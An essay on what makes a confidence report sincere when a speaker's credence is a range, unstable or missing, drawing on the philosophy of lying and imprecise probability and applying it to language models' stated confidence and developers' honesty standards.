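# Honest confidence reports when a speaker's credence is imprecise, unstable or missing

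## Confidence reports and the usual test of sincerity

A confidence report is a statement of how confident the speaker is in a claim, such as "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain", "I'm fairly sure she left" or "no idea". Weather forecasters, doctors and witnesses give confidence reports, and people now ask for them from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who acts on such a report needs the speaker's confidence to be a decent guide to the facts, and needs the speaker to report that confidence honestly.

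Philosophers usually explain honesty in confidence reports in terms of credence, a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On this account, an honest speaker states the number they hold, but many speakers don't hold one. A person may have only a rough range in mind, lean one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday with no new evidence, or never have thought about the question. Such a speaker can still give a single number (a point report), give a lower and an upper number (a range report), or say "I don't know", and it is not obvious which is honest.

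### Sincerity and calibration

A report is sincere when it matches the speaker's state of mind, whether or not that state fits the world. Calibration is a matter of fit with the world. A speaker is calibrated if their claims turn out true about as often as their stated confidence implies, so that, for example, about 70% of the claims they give 70% confidence are true.

Suppose two radiologists look at the same 100 X-rays, 60 of which show a fracture. The first is 0.9 confident of a fracture every time and says so. Each report is sincere, but the reports are badly calibrated because only 60 per cent of the X-rays show a fracture. The second is 0.9 confident of a fracture in 50 of the X-rays and 0.3 confident in the other 50. But this radiologist wants to stay out of trouble, knows that about 60 per cent of patients who come for this X-ray have a fracture, and says 0.6 every time. These reports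 are perfectly calibrated, but none of them is sincere. We can detect the first radiologist's poor calibration by comparing the reports with the outcomes, but to detect the second's insincerity we also need some access to what that radiologist really thinks.

In *Lying and Certainty*, the philosopher Marsili sets out the usual test of sincerity. An assertion expresses a state of mind, and it is insincere when that state differs from the one the speaker is in. For credences, the difference is |e − b|, where e is the credence expressed and b is the credence held, and a report is insincere when this difference is significant. A speaker with a credence of 0.75 passes by saying "probably" and fails by saying "certainly". The quality of the speaker's grounds doesn't matter, because the test concerns only the speaker's own conviction. Marsili attaches 0.75 to "probably" purely for illustration and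 cares only about the order of such words on the scale, so the test tolerates some imprecision, but it still requires a value for b.

### How much disbelief makes a lie

Much of the careful work on this gap comes from the literature on lying, where the narrower question is how far a speaker must disbelieve a plain assertion before it counts as a lie. The traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe the claim false, is too narrow. In Marsili's example, a political leader named George tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction while thinking that it probably has none. George does not outright believe the claim false, yet his statement is intuitively a lie.

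In 2006, Thomas Carson proposed two revised conditions for lying. The strong version requires that the speaker believe the claim false or probably false. If "probably" means 0.75, a George who is 0.6 confident that there are no weapons is not lying, and Marsili sees no reason why 0.75 should make the claim a lie when 0.6 does not. Carson's weak version requires only that the speaker not believe the claim true. It counts George as lying at 0.6, but it also counts everyone who speaks without any opinion on the matter, whom Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters. Marsili would rather call these speakers misleading than lying, and proposes a comparative condition that falls between Carson's two, under which a liar is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true.

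| George's state of mind | Traditional | Carson, strong | Carson, weak | Marsili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain there are no weapons | lie | lie | lie | lie |
| 0.75 confident there are none | no lie | lie | lie | lie |
| 0.6 confident there are none | no lie | no lie | lie | lie |
| Evenly split, at 0.5 | no lie | no lie | lie | no lie |
| No opinion | no lie | no lie | lie | no lie |

The comparative condition does not strictly need numbers. Marsili also words it as a comparison between two strengths of confidence, to avoid assuming that every belief is an estimate of probability. This version does not require an exact b, but it still requires two strengths that can be compared.

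While all of these conditions concern the speaker, Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, starts from the hearer. People need accurate credences to get what they want, so Krauss argues that liars are blameworthy because of the risk they impose on those who trust them. Krauss calls the inaccuracy that a speaker expects to add to a trusting hearer's credence "expected epistemic damage", and replaces the old belief condition with a "worse-off requirement", under which a speaker lies only if this expected damage is greater than zero. Krauss assumes that speakers, who estimate the damage themselves, regard their own credence as the most accurate one available.

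A little algebra makes the idea concrete. Krauss leaves the measure of inaccuracy open; suppose it is squared error. A speaker with credence b expects a hearer's credence x to have an error of b(1 − x)² + (1 − b)x², which simplifies to (x − b)² + b(1 − b). If an assertion moves the hearer from x to y, the second term cancels and the expected damage is

(y − b)² − (x − b)².

Krauss argues against the comparative condition with the case of a speaker who has credence 0.51 in a claim and flatly asserts it to a hearer with credence 0.5, who then moves to 0.8. The speaker leans towards the claim, so the assertion is not a lie under the comparative condition. Yet judged by the speaker's own credence, the hearer is now worse off, with an expected damage of 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.08. A speaker with credence 0.1 who produced the same shift would expect damage of 0.33, about four times as much. For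 Krauss, the two cases differ only in the size of the risk.

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, answers with three cases. In the first, the speaker is certain that a claim is true and denies it to a hearer who is already certain that it is false. The denial cannot make the hearer's credence any less accurate, so the expected damage is zero and the worse-off requirement does not class the denial as a lie, although it plainly is one. The second case is the same except that the hearer starts with a credence of 0.1 in the claim instead of 0. The denial can now do damage, so the requirement is met, even though nothing about the speaker has changed. In the third case, speaker and hearer both have a credence of 0.8 in the claim, the speaker asserts it, and the hearer's credence rises slightly. The expected damage is positive, so under the requirement the speaker attracts the same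 kind of blame as a liar for trying to tell the truth. Benton points out that the comparative condition gets all three cases right.

Jung's *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, adds that Krauss's account misses bald-faced lies, which leave the audience no worse off because nobody believes them. This objection is weaker than Benton's. Krauss had bald-faced lies in mind and made the requirement depend on what would happen if the hearer did trust the speaker. Benton's first hearer does trust the speaker, but the speaker still cannot change that hearer's view.

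In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, a reply to Krauss, Marsili treats a speaker with credence 0.51 as a borderline case on which intuitions are too weak to decide anything. He then distinguishes two wrongs. A lie is wrong as a lie because it breaks a norm of sincerity, more severely the less the speaker believes the claim. Most lies are also wrong as attempts to deceive, and Krauss's expected damage is a fair measure of that second wrong. This distinction seems right, but it leaves confidence reports with two standards that can conflict, one about matching the speaker's mind and one about what the hearer ends up thinking. They conflict in a case Krauss discusses, where a speaker with credence 0.6 in a claim denies it to a hearer with credence 0.9, knowing that the hearer's credence will fall to about 0.6 and no further. The denial misstates the speaker's view but, as the speaker sees it,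 improves the hearer's.

Jung's own proposal uses no threshold. Assertions and beliefs both vary in strength, and a speaker can weaken an assertion with "I think" or strengthen it with "I swear". Jung therefore measures a lie by subtracting how strongly the speaker believes the claim from how strongly they assert it. The result is close to the gap |e − b|, but Jung treats it as a degree of lying instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Marsili, who holds that one statement can be more insincere than another but not more of a lie, would resist that label. The subtraction also assumes that commitment and belief share a scale, and Jung leaves open how to interpret a negative result, where a speaker believes a claim more strongly than they assert it.

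That last situation matters because people judge overstated confidence more harshly than understated confidence. Suppose George is 0.75 confident that Iraq has the weapons. "Certainly" expresses 1 and "perhaps" expresses 0.5, so each is off by 0.25, but "certainly" sounds more insincere. Marsili's explanation is that such words both indicate how confident the speaker is and determine how firmly the speaker vouches for the claim. Someone who says "certainly" therefore breaks a stronger commitment, while someone who says "perhaps" seems to be prudently refusing to say more than they know. A statement that is weakened enough is no longer an assertion, so it may mislead but cannot be a lie.

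The asymmetry is harder to apply to numerical reports. A speaker who reports 0.1 for a claim when their credence is 0.4 understates their confidence in the claim and overstates, by the same amount, their confidence that it is false. The cautious direction is towards the middle of the scale, or towards saying less, which is probably part of the appeal of "I don't know". But a speaker who says "I don't know" when their credence is 0.9 has still misreported their state of mind.

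### Sardines

Every condition so far takes the speaker's confidence as given and concerns what the speaker did with it. An example in Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* makes it hard to take that confidence as given. Mahtani asks how confident you are that a neighbour of Mahtani's has at least one tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. You can easily give 0.5 as your confidence that a fair coin will land heads, but no number comes to mind for the sardines. If pressed, you might say 0.352, but you could as easily have said 0.353, and it is hard to see what about you would make one of these your credence rather than the other.

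One classic reply is to find the number by betting. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, imagined someone who must name a rate p for a bet. A bookmaker then chooses the stake S. The bettor pays pS and receives S if the claim is true, but the bookmaker may make S negative, which swaps their roles. Suppose the claim is that a fair coin will land heads. If the bettor names 0.8, the bookmaker sets S at £10 and collects £8 for a bet worth £5. If the bettor names 0.2, the bookmaker sets S at −£10 and pays £2 for a bet worth £5. Only 0.5 prevents the bookmaker from gaining in this way, so the bettor has reason to name the credence they have. In the sardines case, the bettor would certainly name a number, but on a whim. In a situation hardly different from the actual one, with the same evidence, they would have named another. Mahtani takes this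 instability to be typical of the cases in which people doubt that a speaker has a precise credence.

Mahtani considers the conclusion that you have no credence about the sardines, but sets it aside because the same argument would prove that you have no resting heart rate. Your resting heart rate is the rate at which your heart would beat if you were at rest, and there are many equally good ways of resting, each with a slightly different rate. Yet a doctor can ask for the figure and use it in a diagnosis, and it is surely above 20 beats a minute and below 200. A test of sincerity should be able to distinguish a speaker whose credence has no exact value from one who has no credence at all.

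So imagine three people whom someone asks how likely it is that the neighbour has sardines.

- **Speaker A** has thought about it, and A's credence spans the values from 0.4 to 0.7. No value in between is more A's own than the rest. (Philosophers model such a state with a set of probability functions, a credal set.)
- **Speaker B** has a definite credence each time, but it depends on the setting. When the talk is of the neighbour's well-stocked kitchen, B's credence is 0.7. When the talk is of how few people still eat tinned fish, it is 0.4. B has the same evidence on both occasions.
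- **Speaker C** has never considered the matter and has formed no credence, not even a rough one.

Suppose each of them says "0.55". For A, the gap |e − b| can be anything from 0 to 0.15, depending on which value in the range is used for b, and by hypothesis no fact settles which to use. For B, the gap is 0.15 whichever credence is used, so 0.55 matches neither. If B says "0.7" instead, the gap is 0 or 0.3, and someone has to decide which of B's two credences the report should match. For C, there is no b. Using 0.5 would be a mistake, because a credence of 0.5 is itself a view: that sardines are exactly as likely as no sardines. If any of the three answers with a range or with "I don't know", the test also lacks an e, since neither answer gives a single number.

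The test can still rule out some reports here. If A said "0.95", the gap would be at least 0.25 for every value in A's range, so the report would be insincere on any reading. But the test doesn't settle whether the reports A would be tempted to give are sincere.

The conditions for lying do not solve the test's problem. Suppose A gives no number and simply says "She has sardines." On the comparative condition, this is a lie if A is more confident that she has none. A is more confident of that at 0.4 but not at 0.7, and A's range contains both. Krauss's measure has the same problem. If the hearer moves from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected damage is 0.15 when b is 0.4 and −0.03 when b is 0.7, so A's remark is expected to harm the hearer at the first value and help at the second. Because B's credence is unstable, B's remark would be a lie in one conversation and honest in the next. C would not be lying,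 as Marsili wants for speakers with no opinion, but that does not make a number from C sincere.

### Looking for a language model's credence

With a language model, researchers must first decide where to look for b, and they look in three places. A model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so they can ask it a yes-or-no question and read off the probability it assigns to "yes". They can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each answer comes up. Or they can ask the model how confident it is and take the number in its answer, called its verbalised confidence.

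These three figures can differ. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.62 on the sardines, answer "yes" in 80 runs out of 100 when it reasons before answering, and state a confidence of 70 per cent. Whether the stated confidence is sincere depends on which figure counts as the model's credence. If the stated figure counts, the model could never be insincere. Otherwise, the model has overstated its confidence if its credence is 0.62 and understated it if its credence is 0.8. It may also be that none of the three is a credence, and experiments have some bearing on that question.

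Developers have nonetheless written standards for how their models should speak about uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, comes close to the usual test. Under the heading "Calibrated", it asks Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The words "actually has" presuppose that the model has a degree of confidence that a statement can match or miss, and "more or less" rules out understatement as well as overstatement. Under the same heading, the constitution also asks for uncertainty that fits the evidence, which is calibration in the strict sense, and the two demands can conflict. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in claims of a kind that turn out true 60 per cent of the time, it would have to say 0.9 to match its own confidence but 0.6 to be calibrated.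 Ideally the model's credence would move to 0.6, but training that corrected only the stated number would produce something like the second radiologist.

The item also allows other reports, since Claude should acknowledge its "lack of knowledge when relevant". Elsewhere in the section, Anthropic condemns deliberately vague answers when the aim is to avoid controversy or placate people. On that wording, the motive is what makes a range or an "I don't know" dishonest, so a speaker in A's position could honestly give a range. How literally to take the talk of Claude's beliefs is another question. In the preface to the web edition of *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic explains that it uses terms normally reserved for humans partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

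OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganises that guidance around five values, one of which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) lists as "Be honest and transparent". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases this value as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". As paraphrased, the value presupposes less than Anthropic's sentence does. There must be some fact about what the model is uncertain of, but that fact need not be a number, so A's range and C's "I don't know" could both satisfy the standard.

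## Credences that span a range of values

Speaker A's credence that the neighbour has sardines spans 0.4 to 0.7. Philosophers disagree about what such a range represents, and the answer determines what A has to report to be sincere.

### The credal set

A probability function gives every claim a number from 0 to 1. A claim that is certain to be true gets 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their numbers. On the traditional view, a single function captures all of a speaker's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out an alternative that represents the speaker by a set of functions, called the credal set. A claim's lower probability is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

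A's set contains functions for every value from 0.4 to 0.7. Here are three of them, with invented numbers for two other claims about the neighbour's cupboard.

| | Sardines | No sardines | Baked beans | More than ten tins of sardines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Function 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Function 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

If functions 1 and 3 are the extremes, "sardines" has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.7, and "no sardines" has a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 0.6. The upper probability of a claim is always 1 minus the lower probability of its negation (here, 0.7 = 1 − 0.3).

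People often think of the set as a committee in which each function is a member with exact opinions, and A holds only the opinions that all the members share. They all put sardines above 0.3, so A is more than 0.3 confident of sardines. They disagree about whether sardines are more likely than not, so A has no view on that. They all think baked beans are more likely than sardines, so A does too. Someone who knew only the two ranges could not work this out, because the range for beans (0.5 to 0.8) overlaps the range for sardines. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the set of functions as the proper representation of a speaker's beliefs and the ranges only as summaries.

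When A learns something, A updates every function in the set. In a case from Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, A learns that the neighbour does not have more than ten tins. This rules out one way for the sardine claim to be true, so for each function, A subtracts the probability of more than ten tins from the probability of the sardine claim and rescales the result. Function 1 moves from 0.4 to (0.40 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.39. Function 3 moves from 0.7 to (0.70 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 0.67. A's new range is 0.39 to 0.67, slightly lower than before.

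### Why have a range at all?

You have two coins. You know that the first is fair, and you have watched it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. You know only that the second comes from a factory that can make coins of any bias. If you must have an exact credence in heads, you will probably choose 0.5 for both. Your evidence about the fair coin supports 0.5, whereas you choose it for the second coin because you have no evidence favouring heads over tails. The evidence is equally balanced in the two cases, but you have much more of it for the fair coin, and giving both a credence of 0.5 hides this. A credal set shows the difference because every function in it gives 0.5 to heads on the fair coin, while the values for the second coin spread widely, on some views from 0 to 1.

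The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credences, argues that an exact credence about the mystery coin commits you to more than you might think. If you treat every bias as equally likely, then every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely too, and the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This is slightly more than 1/6, the probability that a fair die lands on one, so you ought to prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet that the die lands on one. Joyce asks whether you know enough about the coin to conclude that. Carr (2019) quotes this passage and disputes it in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*.

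Defenders of exact credences reply that the two credences of 0.5 differ in resilience, which is how little a credence is expected to move when more evidence comes in. If each coin now lands heads three times in a row, your credence in heads stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 0.8 for the mystery coin, assuming you started by treating all its possible biases as equally likely. So the way an exact credence would change can reflect the amount of evidence behind it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience does not justify the common preference for betting on the fair coin, since at 0.5 the two bets have the same expected value.

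The other main argument for ranges concerns choices. Suppose A can have either a ticket that pays £100 if the neighbour has sardines or a ticket that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads, and A has no preference. Suppose A still has no preference when the coin ticket's prize rises to £101. If A had thought the tickets equally valuable, the increase would have made A prefer the coin ticket. The members of A's committee value the sardine ticket at anything from £40 to £70, and the coin ticket's value has only risen from £50 to £50.50, so they are still divided. This insensitivity to small improvements distinguishes a person who can't rank two options from one who ranks them as equal. It is weaker evidence for a range than it first appears, though, because someone with an exact credence who couldn't tell what it was might hesitate in the same way.

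### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a credence that spans a range of values. Suppose you are offered two bets, one against a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and one on it. Each bet wins $15 if it is right and loses $10 if it is wrong. You know in advance that you will get both offers, one straight after the other, and that you will learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga concludes that it is irrational to refuse both.

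Someone who has an exact credence p and maximises expected gain will never refuse both bets. The expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p for the bet against and 25p − 10 for the bet on. These add up to 5, so at least one is positive. But suppose your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, as in Elga's example. The bet against is attractive only below 0.6 and the bet on only above 0.4, so each bet is favourable at some credences in your range and unfavourable at others. If you are free to refuse any such bet, you may refuse both and pass up a certain $5.

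These stakes don't quite work for A, because no value from 0.4 to 0.7 makes the bet on the claim unattractive. Elga notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence. For A, changing the stakes to winning £11 or losing £9 is enough. The expected gains are as follows.

| Value in A's range | Bet against sardines | Bet on sardines | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +£3 | −£1 | +£2 |
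| 0.55 | £0 | +£2 | +£2 |
| 0.70 | −£3 | +£5 | +£2 |

Elga considers several decision rules that might stop A from refusing both bets. A could bet as if the credence were 0.55, the midpoint of the range. But then A would value a £100 sardine ticket at exactly £55, and if the evidence can support such an exact price, there was little reason to object to an exact credence. A could instead narrow the range after every choice, so that refusing the bet against sardines would leave only the values from 0.55 upwards. But under that rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather. Finally, A could treat refusing the bet on sardines as irrational only if A has already refused the bet against. Elga objects that for someone who cares only about money, the bet on sardines has the same possible gains and losses whatever came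 before it.

The argument does not work against one rule, maximin, which requires A to choose the option whose worst expected value across the committee is highest. Thinking ahead, A sees that if they refuse the bet against sardines, the bet on sardines will have a worst expected value of −£1, so they will refuse that too and gain nothing. If they accept the first bet, they can guarantee £2 by accepting the second as well, so maximin requires A to take both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point, but adds that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

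Others deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that Elga's reasoning would equally show that all goods must be rankable, which few people conclude. People often can't rank goods such as two very different careers, and a series of choices between such goods can also leave them worse off than they needed to be.

Elga's argument concerns only perfectly rational people. If it succeeds, A is less than perfectly rational but may still have an imprecise credence, and a sincere report has to match A's actual state. The same goes for Berger and Das's argument, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, that for any imprecise state there is an exact one that is just as accurate.

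### A hidden number or no number

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, warns that a set of probability functions can represent two different states of belief. In the first, the speaker's credences fit a single exact function, and the set lists guesses about which one it is. The speaker may be unable to say which guess is right because of poor self-knowledge or a crude method of measurement. In the second, the speaker holds several functions and may properly use any of them in making decisions, so even perfect self-knowledge would not reveal an exact credence. Levi calls the first state "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate", but most philosophers now call the second an imprecise credence.

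The difference can affect which choices are rational, as Levi shows with an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. Then you choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people pick red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. No exact credences support both picks, since the first makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red.

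These people are making a mistake if a single exact function, known or unknown, represents their credences, but not necessarily if several functions do. Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one of the functions, and both of their picks meet that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this pattern of choices may be less common than people think, and that it could also come from suspicion of whoever is offering the bets.

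### When the evidence calls for a range

On Joyce's account, A's credal set should contain more than one credence function when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. The set should then include every function that the evidence does not rule out. Greater intelligence wouldn't help A narrow the range, because A lacks information about the neighbour's cupboard.

Sometimes the evidence settles where the range begins and ends. Tang, in *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, discusses Scott Sturgeon's example of a box about which you know only that between 80 and 90 per cent of the balls in it are red. Sturgeon thinks your credence in drawing a red ball should span exactly those values. But A's evidence about the sardines doesn't settle the endpoints, and this is the account's main weakness. Carr presses the objection that if the evidence is too vague to favour 0.55 over 0.56, it seems too vague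 to favour a range that starts at 0.4 over one that starts at 0.41. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a credal set is a model and needs only as much detail as its purpose requires, just as you can leave out the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball but not when calculating the tides. This is a fair defence of credal sets as a tool, but it gives up the idea that A's credence has exact endpoints at 0.4 and 0.7.

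### When the word "credence" is vague

Mahtani's account in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* handles the ends of the range more easily. It traces the problem to the word "credence", which is vague in the way "bald" is. A person with no hair is bald and a person with 500,000 hairs is not, but the word's meaning doesn't settle whether someone with 5,739 hairs is bald. Under supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the language precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

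Each way of making "credence" precise gives A one exact credence from 0.4 to 0.7, but the number differs from one way to another. "A's credence is above 0.3" is therefore true, and "A's credence is 0.55" is neither true nor false. "A has an exact credence" is also true, because A has one however the word is made precise. The ends of the range can be blurred, because it is also vague which ways of making the word precise are acceptable. Tang calls a state like this an indeterminate credence, meaning that no fact settles which exact value is the speaker's.

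This resembles the committee, but it compares speakers differently. Suppose a fourth speaker, D, is slightly less confident of sardines than A, and their ranges overlap. Each precise version of the language covers both speakers, so "A is more confident than D" is true if it holds on every version. A credal set represents only one person at a time, so its defenders need an extra rule for comparing A with D.

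Decisions are harder for Mahtani's account to handle. Suppose A can pay 55p for a ticket that pays £1 if the neighbour has sardines. Under the ordinary rule of maximising expected value, "A should buy the ticket" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for "A should not buy the ticket". The rule also implies that nobody has the common pair of preferences about Ellsberg's urn, although many people say they do. Mahtani responds by letting decision rules refer to the whole collection of precise versions, which produces rules much like those for credal sets.

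### When the doubt is about the evidence

Carr uses the problem about the ends of the range to argue for exact credences. Defenders of ranges could make the ends less sharp by giving more weight to values in the middle of A's range and less to values near 0.4 and 0.7. Carr says these weights would represent A's credences about which value the evidence supports. If so, the range is unnecessary, because A can have an exact credence of 0.55 in sardines and also be unsure whether 0.55 is the right response to the evidence.

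Carr mentions, but does not rely on, a principle that A's credence in sardines should be an average of the values the evidence might support, weighted by A's credence that it supports each one. If A has credence one quarter that the evidence supports 0.4, one half that it supports 0.55, and one quarter that it supports 0.7, then A's credence in sardines should be 0.55.

This also gives Carr a reply to Joyce's argument about the hundred tosses. You can have an exact credence in fewer than 17 heads and still doubt that your evidence justifies it. A credence of 0.5 in heads also doesn't commit you to thinking that the mystery coin is fair, and you can consistently add that you have no idea what its bias is. For Carr, the exactness of your credence is a fact about you, like your blood pressure, and gives no information about the coin.

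Like Elga, Carr is mainly concerned with what rationality requires, and allows that human credences may be slightly blurred. But A's range is far wider than the blur Carr has in mind, which for a pain might run from 0.2 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ellsberg's urn is the most serious difficulty for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who act on a weighted average of several functions are acting on a single exact function, and no such function supports the common pair of choices. Carr would have to treat those choices as mistakes or explain them some other way.

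### What speaker A has to report

Suppose A considers saying "My credence is exactly 0.55." Accounts differ on whether A's mind contains anything this sentence could match.

| What A's state is | "My credence is exactly 0.55" | What the range from 0.4 to 0.7 describes |
|---|---|---|
| An exact credence that is hard to measure (Levi's "imprecise" case) | True or false, but A can't tell which | How closely anyone can measure A's credence |
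| The range that the evidence calls for (Joyce) | False | A's state of belief |
| A credence in a vague sense of the word (Mahtani) | Neither true nor false | The numbers that could count as A's credence |
| An exact credence with doubt about the evidence (Carr) | Can be true | The credences that A thinks the evidence might support |

If A's credence is exact but hard to measure, A can report a best guess, or a range as a margin of error. This doesn't quite match the original example, in which no value in the range represents A's credence better than any other.

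Joyce's account fits that description directly. A has no number to report, only the range and whatever else the committee agrees on, such as that beans are more likely than sardines. Mahtani's account fits it too, but changes what A can truly say. A can truly say that the credence is above 0.3, that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and even that it is some exact number, but can't truly say which.

Carr would suspect that A has a precise credence but mistakes uncertainty about what the evidence supports for not having one. A could then report both a credence of, say, 0.55 that the neighbour has sardines and a separate uncertainty about whether the evidence supports 0.55 or some other value from 0.4 to 0.7.

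## Stating one number when the credence is a range

Someone asks how likely it is that the neighbour has sardines, and speaker A, whose credence spans 0.4 to 0.7, answers "55 per cent". This differs slightly from "My credence is exactly 0.55", which describes A's state of mind and would be false even if A's credence were 0.551. A's answer expresses a degree of confidence, which it can do more or less faithfully. Marsili draws the same distinction for words such as "certainly". If "Certainly she left" described the speaker's state of mind, a speaker who was 90 per cent confident that she left would be knowingly asserting something false, which seems too harsh. So A's answer might be sincere even though A has no exact credence.

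### Four tests

The most lenient extension of the usual test requires only that the number lie somewhere in A's range. This borrows from a decision rule that Elga considers and rejects, which lets you act as if you had any credence in your range. A much stricter test requires the report to express the whole range. It draws on Joyce's view that a speaker's opinions are only those that every function in the credal set shares.

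Mahtani treats "credence" as a vague word, which suggests another test, that A's report must be true on every precise meaning of the word. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) develops the philosopher Sarah Moss's proposal that people adopt an exact credence when they have to make a decision. A test based on that proposal would require only that A has adopted the number for the purpose at hand.

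These philosophers were writing about choice, belief and truth, so using any of their four ideas to judge whether a report is sincere extends their work. The four ideas are applied below to three answers A could give.

| Test | "55 per cent" | "45 per cent" | "90 per cent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number lies in A's range | passes | passes | fails |
| The report expresses the whole range | fails | fails | fails |
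| The report is true on every precise meaning of "credence" | fails (neither true nor false) | fails (neither true nor false) | fails (false) |
| A has adopted the number for the purpose at hand | passes if A has adopted it | passes if A has adopted it | usually fails |

Requiring only that the number fall within the range is too lenient. Suppose A is selling a sardine ticket to one person and buying one from another. A tells the buyer that the chance of sardines is 70 per cent and the seller that it is 40 per cent. Both numbers fall within A's range, but A chose each to get a better price.

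The test also fails when A reports on several claims at once. A thinks baked beans are more likely than sardines, although the two ranges overlap. If A says "70 per cent for sardines and 50 per cent for beans", each number lies in its range, but together they reverse A's definite opinion. To avoid this, the test would have to require a single member of the committee to agree with all the numbers A gives.

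The requirement to express the whole range is too strict. It would rule out "more than 30 per cent", which A can plainly say sincerely, since it gives part of A's opinion and adds nothing to it. "55 per cent" does add something. *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, assumes that a credence consists entirely of comparisons with one's confidence in other claims. On this view, a person with a credence of 0.55 in sardines thinks sardines are more likely than heads on a coin weighted to land heads 54 per cent of the time, and less likely than heads on one weighted to 56 per cent. A has no opinion about either comparison. But A does think sardines are less likely than heads on a coin weighted to 80 per cent. So "55 per cent" expresses opinions that A lacks, whereas "90 per cent" also expresses opinions that A rejects. The second fault is surely worse, but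 the requirement treats both answers alike.

Mahtani's account in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* does distinguish the two answers, since only "90 per cent" is false on that account. The account may still seem too strict about "55 per cent", but Marsili's test rules out only a significant gap. Marsili gives no threshold, so suppose a gap of 0.2 or more is significant.

- For "55 per cent", the gap is between 0 and 0.15, so the report is sincere on every precise meaning of "credence".
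- For "45 per cent", the gap is between 0 and 0.25, so the report is sincere on some precise meanings and insincere on others.
- For "90 per cent", the gap is between 0.2 and 0.5, so the report is insincere on every precise meaning.

This combination of Marsili and Mahtani gives the most plausible verdicts so far, and it doesn't need a fact about which value is really A's. But with the same threshold, no single number is sincere on every precise meaning once the range is 0.4 wide or more. That rules out every number for the person in Elga's example, whose credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

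### Plain assertions

If a speaker says "She has sardines" without giving a number, Marsili's comparative condition settles whether the speaker is lying, as long as the speaker's whole credence range lies on one side of 0.5. Speaker E's credence in sardines, for example, spans 0.2 to 0.4. Every credence in that range makes "no sardines" the likelier claim, so E is lying by this condition.

A's committee is divided, so the condition, read literally, doesn't make A a liar for saying the same thing. But for the same reason, it wouldn't make A a liar for saying "She has no sardines" either. The condition doesn't determine which of these two opposite assertions would be sincere. If "credence" is vague in Mahtani's way, then in both cases "A is lying" is neither true nor false.

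Marsili allows for borderline cases of insincerity, but has in mind a gradual change from sincere to insincere as a speaker's confidence falls. A's difficulty is that A can't say which side of the middle their confidence is on, not that it has fallen to a middling level.

### Adopting a number in order to decide

In reply to Elga's argument about the two bets, Moss proposes that when people with an imprecise credence have to make a decision, they identify with one exact credence in their range and act on it. No general rule determines which one they should choose, and they may identify with a different one later.

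In Moss's example, your elderly mother has to move in with either you or your sister, who lives in a distant city, and you can't work out where she would be happier. After agonising about it, you conclude that she would be happier with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent-flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would enjoy using the bus. The next morning you have second thoughts, although you have learned nothing new. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you now expect to need the miles to visit your mother at your sister's. If you had accepted both offers, you would have gained a bus ticket. Moss still thinks you haven't been irrational, since people often change their minds about hard questions. But Moss also thinks people can rarely change their minds like this in quick succession, so someone who turns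 down both of Elga's bets, one straight after the other, is usually being irrational.

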